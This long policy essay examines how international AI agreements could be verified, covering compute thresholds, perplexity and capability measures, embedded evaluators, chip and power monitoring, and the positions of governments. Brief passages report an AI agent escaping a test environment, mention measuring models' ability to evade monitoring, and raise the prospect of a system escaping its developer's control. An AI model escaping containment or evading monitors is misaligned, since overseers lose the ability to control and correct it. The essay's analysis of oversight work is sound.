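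Baker and colleagues think this method could eventually leave the smallest margin of error, but it requires each state to trust the chip's supplier. Chinese officials would be unlikely to rely on a record kept by an American company's chip unless their own engineers could examine the design. Owners might also have to replace chips that are not secure enough.

Satellite images can help locate large buildings with heavy cooling equipment and power lines, but Baker and colleagues treat them only as a supplement because they reveal little about how an owner uses a data centre. Power sensors can help inspectors learn more about that use. If a site draws 20 megawatts day and night but its declared work should need only 12, inspectors would ask what the other eight are for. Their estimate depends on knowing how much power each kind of work takes, and researchers still need to improve that knowledge.

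Inspectors can check a declared training run by repeating parts of it. The developer keeps the code, the data and regular snapshots of the model. The inspectors pick a stretch between two snapshots, run it again on a computer that both sides trust, and check whether the result matches the second snapshot. If the developer divides the run into 1,000 stretches and 50 of them are false, inspectors who repeat 60 at random have about a 95% chance of picking at least one false stretch. This repeats only 6% of the work, but for a large run it could still occupy several hundred chips for months. If only one stretch is false, the chance of picking it falls to 6%, so sampling is more likely to detect large violations than small ones.

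Inspectors could also use devices on the cables between chips, because chips that train a model together constantly exchange data. They would look for traffic that does not fit the declared work. Engineers could add some of these devices to existing data centres, but the strongest versions would require redesigned hardware around the chips. Both sides would need to vet the devices, since a device that can read this traffic could also be used to steal a model.

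Governments and companies already test how models behave. But testing a public product tells inspectors nothing about models that a company uses only internally, and little about how the developer trained the one on sale. Inspectors also need to know that the model they test is the one the developer uses, so claim 2 depends on claim 1.

Whistleblower programmes and interviews need no new technology. How well they work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. If 200 people know about a secret project and each has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 87%. With ten people, the chance is under 10%. These figures assume that people decide independently, but colleagues who fear the same government may all keep quiet. Baker and colleagues warn that states could abuse better lie-detection technology.

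Intelligence agencies can gather evidence without anyone's permission, but other members may find it hard to check. A state that received a rival's accusation would want to see the proof, and the rival might withhold it to protect its source.

AI verification is a young field, whereas nuclear inspectors have had decades to improve their methods. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, amodo dates the start of AI verification to a paper published a month before the release of GPT-3 in 2020.

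### The arithmetic of a compute threshold

Most proposals use a compute threshold to decide which training runs to examine. The number of chips a run needs depends on its total compute, the speed of each chip, the share of that speed the developer achieves, and the time available.

A training run that reaches a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's, would need about 29,000 chips running for 100 days. This assumes chips such as Nvidia's H100, which can do 10¹⁵ operations a second and deliver 4 × 10¹⁴ at 40% use. At that rate, the run takes 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, and there are 8.64 million seconds in 100 days. At 700 watts each, the chips would draw about 20 megawatts.

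Newer chips are faster. A 2026 chip in the class of Nvidia's Rubin performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁵ operations a second and draws about 2 kilowatts. Speed also depends on how precisely the chip stores each number. In a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) on the forum LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov puts Rubin's speed with 8-bit numbers at 4.4 times its speed with 16-bit ones.

| A run of 10²⁶ operations in 100 days, at 40% use | H100, 16-bit | 2026 chip, 16-bit | 2026 chip, 8-bit |
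|---|---|---|---|
| **Operations per second, per chip** | 10¹⁵ | 4 × 10¹⁵ | 1.8 × 10¹⁶ |
| **Chips needed** | 29,000 | 7,200 | 1,600 |
| **Power drawn by the chips** | 20 megawatts | 14 megawatts | 3 megawatts |

Cooling, networking and the rest of the servers might roughly double the power use. The number of chips in the table varies by a factor of 18, so a threshold that counts operations also has to specify the type of operation.

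Even 30 megawatts is a modest load for a modern data centre. A one-gigawatt site could hold about 250,000 of the 2026 chips, allowing 4 kilowatts for each chip and its share of cooling and other equipment, and could finish the same run in three days. Inspectors would have little trouble finding such a site, but the run would use only 3% of its capacity over 100 days. Checking the building or its total electricity bill would not be enough to detect the run, so inspectors would need good records of what the chips did.

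### Why the threshold weakens

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that training gets three times more efficient each year. If that continues, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today will take about 3.7 × 10²⁴ in three years. About 270 of the 2026 chips could then train it in 100 days, using half a megawatt.

Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took no more than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took considerably less. The figure includes training after the initial stage. One commenter, backslashN, called this really bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring computation. Another inferred that secret projects would be easier than supporters of a monitored pause had assumed, and that a pause therefore could not last as long.

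Nesov replied that the answer depends on how much computation the more dangerous capabilities need. Anthropic's statement does seem to allow that its largest models, Mythos and Fable, took more than 10²⁶ operations, so a threshold at that level could still catch the largest runs. But it would miss several models that a government would surely want to know about, including some from one of the three leading developers.

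Computation has also moved to later stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict a vast amount of text. In reinforcement learning, it then practises tasks such as coding, and the developer's software rewards good answers. After training, a "reasoning" model can use more computation on a hard question before it answers.

Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, argued that most laws on frontier AI were based on the assumption that larger pretraining runs were the way to better models, just as developers were turning to reasoning. He also thought the gains from pretraining might be stalling, which has not happened. The rest of his argument has held up better. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its index of capabilities began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, roughly when developers adopted reasoning models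 and reinforcement learning. The timing does not prove that these methods caused the speedup, but a rule based only on pretraining would have missed whatever they contributed.

A threshold can include reinforcement learning if the rules specify how to add up the computation. Keep the Future Human gives example rules. If a developer uses a large model to produce training data for a smaller one, the smaller model's total includes the computation used for both. If the large model took 8 × 10²⁵ operations and the small one 3 × 10²⁵, the small one would count as 1.1 × 10²⁶ and cross the threshold. Failed trials that a person discards would not count. The essay also sketches a separate limit of 10²⁰ operations a second on how fast a finished model runs, which is about the speed of 25,000 of the 2026 chips at full capacity. To enforce that limit, inspectors would have to keep watching data centres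 after training ended.

Governments could instead limit the total computation a company uses to make its models more capable, however the company divides it between stages. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, tried to define what such a limit would cover. They want a definition that experts could apply without much disagreement, and under which cutting the computation it covers would slow progress even if companies relabelled their work. Counting everything a company does would be simplest, but they exclude some activities so that companies can still use computation for safety research and for giving outsiders access to models, and they would rather count too much than too little.

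This approach handles the shift to reinforcement learning better than a threshold for each model does. But it would be harder for inspectors, who would need to know the purpose of the work as well as its size, and they cannot use power measurements to distinguish safety research from an attempt to build a better model.

### Measuring capability instead

A capability threshold avoids these problems in principle, because it concerns what a model can do, regardless of how its developer trained it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes how a developer might test whether a model has reached one. Novices simulate key steps in a biological attack, some with the model's help and some without, and the testers measure how much the model improves the novices' success rate. Such a study comes close to the real concern, but it takes time and people, and two laboratories could easily run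 it differently.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a simpler measure in November 2026. According to *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026), he wanted companies to adopt shared limits based on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. The model assigns a probability to every word that might come next. If it gave the correct word a probability of one half and the next correct word one eighth, the geometric mean would be one quarter and the perplexity would be its reciprocal, four. This is the same uncertainty as a choice between four equally likely words. A better model has a lower perplexity. Pretraining loss is the logarithm of perplexity.

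Perplexity reflects improvements in algorithms, which a count of operations misses. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Tenobrus, a METR employee, who thought this made perplexity a much better measure than computation alone but was unsure that it was exactly the right one. Pachocki also published OpenAI's scores, although he acknowledged that this gave competitors a clearer picture of where the company stood.

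A week later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, expanded the idea in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*, which argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and a developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each threshold. Altman and Brockman say the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. They suggest perplexity as the measure, calling it the "closest approximation of model IQ".

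Altman and Brockman say that shared rules would protect cautious companies from being left behind. They write that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped from a test environment, "at a real competitive cost". Their proposal is a promising start on what to measure, but Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they do not propose a level for the first limit, anyone to check compliance or a penalty.

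### Anthropic's objections to perplexity

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the proposal, published Anthropic's loss curve and offered to work on shared measures. He considers loss an excellent research tool, partly because it helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he sees three problems with using it as the basis for a limit. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, sets out these problems with his figures.

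His main objection is that loss does not capture the gains from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o1 have almost the same loss, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3, so a limit based on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 first, even though o3 was the stronger model, with 149 points to GPT-4.5's 137.

He also warns that a developer could very easily make its loss look worse without making the model weaker. If governments or companies limited only pretraining, developers would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of producing models that act against people's intentions. Anthropic has thousands of training environments for this stage, and 凤凰网 reports that the company has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

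Kaplan would track three things alongside loss: a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These are closer than loss to what governments worry about, but much harder to measure. The last is a property of a whole company, so nobody could test it by examining a single model.

The objection about reinforcement learning is hard to answer, because Kaplan's examples are models that OpenAI released. Perplexity could still be useful, though, because a limit on loss could give an early warning during pretraining, before a model can do anything dangerous, with tests of the finished model to follow. Inspectors would need to use the same text for every model and keep it secret so that no developer could train on it. OpenAI measured its own models on private code, which outsiders cannot use to test other developers'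 models.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a METR analysis (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), shows how quickly a limit can become obsolete. It examined the 13 models whose scores OpenAI had published. From 2022 until early 2026, the logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year. Since February 2026 it has fallen by 0.156 a year, about seven times faster. If governments had set a limit on log perplexity 0.15 below that of the best model of early 2026, they might have expected it to hold for almost seven years, but at the new rate developers would reach it in less than a year.

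### Tests that models outgrow

Direct tests of capability keep becoming too easy as models improve. METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, is the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that the time horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months and has reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks.

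METR sets the scale by timing people on the same tasks. At this pace, a horizon of 27 hours would grow to about 270 in a year, or nearly seven working weeks. Timing even a handful of people on tasks that long would be slow and expensive, and the model might have improved again before they finished.

Software tasks are easy to mark because a program either works or doesn't. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two tasks that call for judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the results useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A model can therefore be far better than its human testers at one kind of work and worse at another, and a single threshold would have to combine the two.

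An inspectorate could use several measures and treat a high score on any of them as a reason to look more closely. This would produce more false alarms than a single measure, and governments would need to agree in advance on what a closer look involved. Developers would reasonably want assurance that one ambiguous result could not halt their work for months.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Two American developers recently began giving outsiders much deeper access. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that six METR staff had access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

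OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

The first big test, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, a question Kaplan wants to track. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR concluded capabilities were advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own work on research probably explained most of the increase.

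Readers cannot check much of METR's reasoning because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep out information that "could accelerate other AI developers". That reason may be legitimate, but the redactions seem broad. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and state whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know what evidence is missing.

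This is still a clear improvement on what was possible earlier in the year. Anthropic supplied a draft of an internal review and answered more than two dozen questions for METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which assessed the company's February 2026 risk report. Outside reviewers who depend on a company's answers learn only about what they think to ask.

An international inspector would need more than METR has, starting with a right of access that does not depend on the company's goodwill. Anthropic and OpenAI chose their evaluators and agreed to the terms. Governments are in a similar position. tomsmilton's *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification* points out that the British institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive Anthropic's Mythos for safety testing. An inspector would need the same rights at every frontier developer,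 including Chinese ones, or the developers that gave access could fairly complain.

The inspector would also need to see the data centres. An evaluator with an employee's access can read documents and question researchers, but to confirm that the company has no undeclared project, the inspector would need chip records and power data from every large site the company uses, including rented ones. None of the public descriptions of the two companies' arrangements mentions checking such records.

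The rules on who controls publication would also have to change, because a company accused of a breach could otherwise remove the evidence for it. The company could keep its power to redact the public report if the inspector could send the complete findings to the member governments, or to a small group of cleared officials.

More access does not guarantee a clear verdict, either. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic remained quite uncertain about how to put it together. An inspector can determine fairly firmly whether a run exceeded 10²⁶ operations, but whether AI is speeding up research by a dangerous amount will remain partly a matter of judgement, so governments should expect to disagree about it.

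### Secrets and state security

Developers worry that checks would expose their model weights, algorithms and customers' data, and governments worry about exposing military and intelligence work. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes an ideal scheme as one that shows one side that the other is following the rules while both keep their most important secrets. That would be easy if the information being checked were something like traffic patterns, but difficult for trade secrets such as the formula for Coca-Cola. Much of the important information in frontier AI would also be difficult to check without revealing secrets.

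*AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) argues that new tools could make agreements credible without forcing states or companies to reveal their secrets. In one approach, engineers from both sides build a small computer cluster on the developer's premises, inspect every part of it and seal it. The developer loads its model and training records, and the inspectors load their tests. The cluster releases only an agreed answer, such as whether the model stayed below a set threshold, so the inspectors never see the model's weights.

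This would also protect the inspectors' secrets, since a good test of whether a model can help with nuclear weapons may itself contain information that no government wants to give to a company or a rival. It would be hard to convince both sides that the cluster hides nothing. States with excellent hackers would have strong reasons to try to compromise it, and Baker and colleagues list trusted clusters and tamper-proof enclosures as technologies that engineers still need to develop. A yes-or-no answer also gives inspectors little information to work with if they suspect that a test was badly designed.

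Military data centres are harder to inspect than commercial ones. A government might let foreign inspectors put a sealed power sensor at a commercial site, but it is unlikely to let them analyse the traffic inside a site that runs intelligence software. If an agreement exempted military sites, inspectors could not confirm that nobody was training a forbidden model there. As a compromise, governments could declare the number of these sites and their total chip capacity, so that other states would know how much computing capacity was exempt. The IAEA has a similar gap in its inspections when states withdraw nuclear material for naval reactors.

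Some checks would also give their operators power over those being checked. Engineers could build chips that block computations that break an agreement's rules, so the same device would both verify and enforce the agreement. Whoever controlled the approval system could then block computing in another country's hospitals and banks as well as its training runs. Baker and colleagues recommend requiring several parties to approve any such action. They also warn more generally that verification without restraints could expose sensitive information, hinder innovation and concentrate power. Partly for this reason, they limit verification to large-scale computing.

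Governments and companies could test much of this before agreeing on any limits. Baker and colleagues suggest pilot programmes, such as voluntary commitments by companies or projects with the government institutes that test AI. They also want skilled attackers to try to defeat each method before anyone relies on it. A developer that already hosts outside evaluators could let them meter one data centre and rerun part of one declared training run. The results would show negotiators how large the errors are and how much confidential information the inspectors had to see.

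## Would states accept such a body, and could it work without the United States or China?

The United States rejects any international body with authority over AI developers, and Russia wants each state to decide on its own controls. China supports global governance of AI through the UN but has not offered to let inspectors into Chinese companies. Most of the governments that have asked for an institution have few frontier developers for it to inspect. They could achieve a fair amount on their own, chiefly by testing the models that companies want to sell to them. But they could not check how American and Chinese companies use models internally, or make those companies stop.

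### Why declarations leave mechanisms out

Some governments like declarations because they contain no mechanisms. Some of the governments Forteau consulted valued non-binding agreements for being flexible and informal, and a duty to admit inspectors would make such an agreement less flexible and more formal. Other governments want more, as Britain did when it refused to sign the Paris Statement in 2025.

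When governments with such different wishes have to agree unanimously, the agreement can go no further than the least willing one will accept. Suppose each government has a 90% chance of accepting a clause on inspections and decides independently of the others. The chance that all of them accept it is 39% in a group of nine and 12% in a group of 20. The real odds are probably worse, because the governments most likely to object are those that host developers, and the clause achieves little without them.

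Drafters may have to choose between a clause creating an oversight body and the signatures of the United States and China. The G20's September 2026 text had both countries' support but created no body. Norway and Finland asked for a body in the Call for Control, which neither the United States nor China signed.

### What the United States objects to

AI came up in 128 of the 194 speeches in the UN General Assembly's general debate that month. Only five delegations had raised it four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation. Donald Trump used his speech to reject what he called a "globalist scheme" for controlling the technology. He said his government would promote AI rather than restrain it, but would also watch it closely, Xinhua reported.

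The next day his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned the Security Council about dialogue drifting into global governance. He also said that rapid progress at the frontier was no reason to pause, according to Xinhua. Kratsios had taken the same position at the Council a year earlier, rejecting "centralized control and global governance of AI", according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*.

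The US administration has offered other countries an alternative. Prokerala's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, presented "innovation sovereignty" and a declaration on the opportunities of AI at a summit of Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on technology supply chains. Under innovation sovereignty, free-market economies would work together on new technology instead of each building its own supply chain. Countries that joined would get closer ties to American technology but no say over how American companies develop it.

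A reasonable argument supports the American position. Most frontier developers are American, so an international rule would restrict the United States more than anyone else, while a rival that cheated could catch up. If AI brings large gains in medicine and productivity, delay would also postpone those gains. The argument is weaker as a reason to refuse all outside checks, since a test or an incident report need not delay development for long.

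In September Trump wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, contrasted this position even with Xi Jinping's. Trump softened a little in early November, saying "I don't mind guardrails" provided they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026). But on 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", though he also said AI's "bad elements" needed careful management (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026).

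These statements are easier to reconcile if the administration objects mainly to an outside authority rather than to every possible rule. It agreed to an incident channel with China and obtained safety commitments with dates attached from American developers. It would probably never accept inspectors who answer to a UN board, but it might accept a deal in which American officials also get to check on Chinese companies.

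### What China and Russia want from the UN

China's ambassador to the UN, Fu Cong, told the Security Council that the world should soon have an AI governance framework with broad consensus. He wanted the UN to be the main channel and developing countries to have a stronger voice. He also called for better regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation to deal with AI's risks, according to Xinhua.

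Much of his speech, however, was about access to technology. Fu said countries have the right to choose their own AI products, and that exclusive "small circles" hold back poorer countries and split technical standards. In November he warned the Council against overstretching the concept of national security and "erecting technological barriers", according to Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026). He does not seem to have named the United States on either occasion, but American limits on chip exports fit the description.

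The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) describes China as not opposed to international oversight within a UN framework. That would be a major opening if oversight included inspections, but Fu's reported remarks did not mention any. China also risks little by supporting global governance as long as the United States is sure to block it. Beijing could show that its support is serious by letting outsiders test unreleased models from Alibaba or DeepSeek.

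A UN process also suits China because China has a veto in the Security Council, and developing countries, many of which share its views on access, hold most of the votes in the General Assembly. China has neither advantage in a group like the one that met in Paris in November 2026.

Russia agreed in the Security Council that people must keep control of AI, but its representative said that each state should decide on its own controls. He also wanted international talks to be inclusive, intergovernmental and based on consensus, Xinhua reported. Those terms would exclude an inspectorate with its own powers, give Russia a veto over any text, and probably prevent companies from signing alongside states. Russia has no leading frontier developer, so an oversight body could do most of its work without Russian consent, but Russia could block any binding order from the Security Council.

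### France, Britain and the states that asked for an institution

France chaired the Council meeting. Its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, said that developers should not increase AI's capabilities faster than people learn to understand and control the risks. He urged states to write common rules within the UN and build a global mechanism for governing AI. A day earlier, President Emmanuel Macron had told the General Assembly that a race to develop frontier models was under way and that France intended to take part. He wanted every region to have its own models and computing power and to "build the capacity to audit these models" instead of relying on a few companies.

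These aims are compatible, but they lead to different institutions. A French audit office would answer to the French government and could examine any model sold in France. An international office could also examine Mistral, a French company. France did not sign the Call for Control, and the declaration from the meeting it hosted in November was much more hesitant about a new body than its foreign minister had been in September.

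British Prime Minister Andy Burnham told reporters in September that Britain's relations with the EU, the United States and China, and the expertise of its AI Security Institute, could make it an "honest broker". He wanted a middle course between AI's benefits and dangers, according to *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026). At the Council, his foreign secretary called for safe AI, more transparency from companies and better protection against accidents.

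The signatories of the Call for Control went furthest, and their interests help explain why. An international institution would give them some influence over American developers while placing little burden on their own industries. Few of the inspections would take place in the states asking for them, though this doesn't make the request insincere.

### States that put access first

Many governments worry more about being left out of AI than about losing control of it. South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, told the General Assembly that AI would deepen inequality unless countries prepared for it, and promised a global AI hub to work on problems such as health and food security. China leads a group of states that cooperate on AI skills and infrastructure. China's UN ambassador told this group in May that governance has to keep pace with the technology, and linked AI to the UN's development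 goals (Fu, 2026, *Remarks by China's Permanent Representative to the UN Ambassador Fu Cong*).

A government that wants access may also want strict rules. Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, accused a handful of technology companies of running "a race with no ethical boundaries" and bypassing the UN and its scientific panel. He called the failure to take up the regulation of AI and big technology companies an "unforgivable historical omission".

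States seeking access to advanced AI could model a bargain on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Countries without nuclear weapons accepted inspections, and in return the treaty recognised their right to peaceful nuclear technology and the nuclear powers promised to pursue disarmament. An AI treaty could similarly offer computing power or cheap access to models. But most of the states seeking access are not the ones inspectors would need to visit. Their support would make an oversight body more legitimate, but it would not get inspectors into laboratories in California or Hangzhou.

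### Obstacles that any government would face

Even a government that wanted oversight would have to deal with military secrecy. In July 2025 the US Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, so an exemption for military work could shield part of the leading commercial developers' work from oversight.

Inspections could also threaten a developer's commercial advantage. A developer six months ahead of its rivals may earn most of the profit on a new model in those months, and a leak from an inspector could end the lead. Its home government also has tax revenue and jobs at stake. Each government may also suspect that its rival wants inspections mainly for espionage.

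AI also changes faster than diplomats negotiate. The Stimson Center's *AI on the Agenda* observes that many UN procedures date from the era of telegrams. At the pace METR measured, the length of software tasks a model can complete would grow about a hundredfold during two years of treaty talks, so the finished treaty could describe models unlike those in use.

### The case against a new body

Rapid change can also be an argument against founding a body at all, because early rules may lock in mistakes. If officials had written a treaty at Bletchley in 2023, they would probably have limited pretraining and missed the later shift to reinforcement learning.

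Treaty bodies can be very slow to reform. In 1999 the IAEA's members approved an expansion of its Board from 35 seats to 43, but by 2025 too few had ratified the change for it to take effect. Founders of an AI body could avoid some of this delay by putting thresholds in an annex that technical staff can revise, as MIRI's draft treaty does. But a government that is reluctant to accept fixed limits is unlikely to be more willing to accept limits that foreign officials can change.

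A different objection is that governments could protect people better by making society more resilient. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they argue that how fast it affects the world will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on capabilities. They call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks.

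A hospital that keeps offline backups and fixes security flaws quickly is safer from attackers whichever AI model they use. Inspections in California don't protect it if the attacker has downloaded an open model, or if the developer's home country never joined the agreement. Any country can start building this kind of resilience today without US or Chinese approval.

Resilience also has limits. Offline backups do not stop an engineered virus, and poor countries can least afford the necessary staff and equipment. If a very capable system escaped its developer's control, other countries might have little time to adapt. Defenders also need warning of new threats, which an international body could provide by collecting incident reports. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan themselves urge institutional reform. Their argument is therefore a good reason not to put all the effort into a treaty, but a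 weaker reason to oppose modest bodies that share warnings and test results.

### What willing states could do by themselves

Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) finds that middle powers, countries with some influence but no leading AI industry, increasingly recognise the need to cooperate, and argues that Britain should help them do so. A coalition of these countries would have several ways to influence developers elsewhere.

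The most powerful lever for a coalition without the United States or China is access to its market. Suppose an American developer has an annual turnover of €60 billion, earns a quarter of it in coalition countries, and keeps 40% of those sales as profit. The coalition's market is then worth €6 billion a year to the company. If the coalition requires outside tests that cost €500 million a year, including the cost of delayed releases, the company will comply. If the coalition tells it to give up its next model, at a cost of €20 billion, the company will leave the market instead. The coalition can therefore use market access to obtain tests and incident reports much more easily than a halt in development. The EU already uses this power through its AI Office.

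The company's home government may also step in. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs and chip export limits against countries whose digital rules he thought discriminated against American companies. A coalition whose hospitals and ministries depend on American models would have to take such a threat seriously.

Member states might find it easier to set conditions as customers. They could, for example, agree to buy AI for public services only from developers that pass common tests and report serious incidents within 72 hours. This would not require a treaty, and a developer that broke its contract could lose it. The approach works best if buyers have a choice of developers. If none of the leading developers accepted the conditions, member states would have to use weaker models or drop the conditions.

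Members could also share the work of testing. Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their models, so testers in Canada or Kenya can examine those models without the Chinese government's consent. But these tests come too late to stop a release, and they do not cover models that companies do not release.

The chip supply chain would give a coalition without the United States less leverage than it seems to. The Netherlands, home of the chip-machine maker ASML, signed both the Call for Control and the Paris Declaration. But ASML's machines contain American parts, including a light source made in California, so the United States has a say in where they go. Withholding new machines would also take years to have much effect, because existing machines and chips would keep working. Meanwhile, the coalition's own customers would face shortages.

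The table shows roughly how much the main functions of an oversight body depend on the United States and China. The middle column covers only American membership, because a body without the United States would leave out most frontier developers.

| Function | Neither joins | Only the United States joins | Both join |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Shared evidence** | Works, from published research and tests of public models | Could add findings from American testers | Could add findings from Chinese testers |
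| **Incident warnings** | Members learn what victims notice and what companies choose to report | Could cover incidents that American developers find internally | Could cover nearly all frontier developers |
| **Tests before sale** | Possible where companies want access to members' markets | The home government can require them too | One set of tests could serve most of the world |
| **Checks on internal models** | Mainly developers based in member states, such as Mistral | Most frontier developers | Nearly all frontier developers |
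| **Limits on development** | Little effect | Lasts only until Chinese companies catch up | Possible, if each side can verify the other's compliance |

Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, argues that Britain can lead on global guardrails against loss of control, but that it needs the United States and China to join. That seems right for loss of control, since the danger may begin with a model its developer has never released. The claim applies less to product safety, where a large market can set rules for foreign companies, as the EU does.

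A coalition without the main powers can also weaken later. More than 160 states joined the 1997 landmine treaty, but the United States, Russia and China never did. In 2025 Finland gave notice that it would leave because neighbouring Russia remained free to use landmines. An AI coalition could lose members for a similar reason if its rules held back their companies but not competitors in other countries.

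Competing regimes led by the G7 and China are another risk. Chan and Alden warn that they could split technical standards and disrupt the trade in AI, while the new UN mechanisms could prove ineffective. Coalition members could reduce the risk of such a split by publishing their tests and letting any country use them.

### Starting with Washington and Beijing

The opposite strategy is for the United States and China to make an agreement first and let others join later. Two governments can settle on wording faster than 20, and these two have jurisdiction over nearly all frontier developers. Each also has intelligence services that could help it check the other's compliance. A bilateral deal would avoid the American objection to international bodies, at least at the start.

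Nuclear arms control provides a precedent. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to ban nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and opened the treaty to all states within days. More than 100 joined. France and China, which were still developing their arsenals, refused and went on testing in the atmosphere for years. The ban covered only tests that governments could detect from a distance, so underground tests, which were harder to tell from earthquakes, remained legal.

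An AI agreement along these lines might begin with something both sides can observe or would want to report, such as a serious incident or a very large data centre. The channel that Trump and Xi agreed on in September could be a start if the two governments define what they must report. The harder parts, including checks on internal models, might have to wait, as a ban on underground tests did.

Other countries would have reason to be wary of an agreement between the United States and China. The two governments could write rules that protect their own companies, or trade safety measures for concessions on tariffs. Countries that had no say in the terms might not want to enforce them. Such an agreement would also be hard to reconcile with China's complaints about "small circles".

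One remedy would be to have the UN endorse a bilateral agreement once it is reached. In 2015, the Security Council unanimously endorsed a deal that six powers and the EU had negotiated to limit Iran's nuclear programme. A Council resolution gives other states a stake in an agreement, but this one did not stop the United States from leaving the deal less than three years later under a new president, Trump.

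The two strategies can support each other. The Center on International Cooperation sees coalitions, the US-China deal on incidents and the UN's processes moving in parallel, and thinks they might eventually come together at the UN. Coalition members could develop definitions and tests that Washington and Beijing could adopt without having to accept each other's. But if a coalition creates a body first, either power may refuse to join because it did not help write the rules.

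A serious accident could change what both powers will accept. Wilkinson (2026), in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, argues that a crisis could lead to lasting global rules if decision-makers are well prepared, and recommends drafting treaty frameworks and agreeing on red lines beforehand. Nuclear history supports this advice. The IAEA published guidelines on reporting nuclear accidents a year before the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, and governments adopted the convention on early notification five months after it. However, that convention only requires states to report accidents, and the AI incidents of summer 2026 did not persuade the United States to accept even a reporting requirement from an international body.

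### What could change in 2027

The Democrats won both houses of the US Congress in November 2026 and take control in January. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. According to Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), strong AI legislation is much more likely than before. Such a law would still need Trump's signature, or two-thirds majorities in both houses to override his veto.

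Congress cannot make a president negotiate a treaty, and the Senate can approve one only by a two-thirds vote, which would take Republican support. Congress has more influence over what happens inside the United States. It could subpoena internal incident reports and make them public. A federal law requiring outside testing would give an international body an American regulator to work with, and would remove the developers' argument that only their foreign rivals are free of rules.

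Britain takes over the G20 presidency in the same period and wants to use it for the Manchester Compact. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), summarising Politico's reporting, describes the plan as a "coalition of the willing" facing American reservations, Chinese ambitions and pressure from technology companies. Internal disagreements and a very tight timetable add to the difficulty.

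Britain's limited regulation of AI at home may also weaken its case when it asks other governments to accept independent checks. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government, under pressure from Parliament for stronger oversight, has decided to seek international agreement before introducing a dedicated AI law. Waiting avoids creating British rules that clash with a later global standard. But if every government waits for an agreement before legislating, an international body will have few national regulators to rely on.

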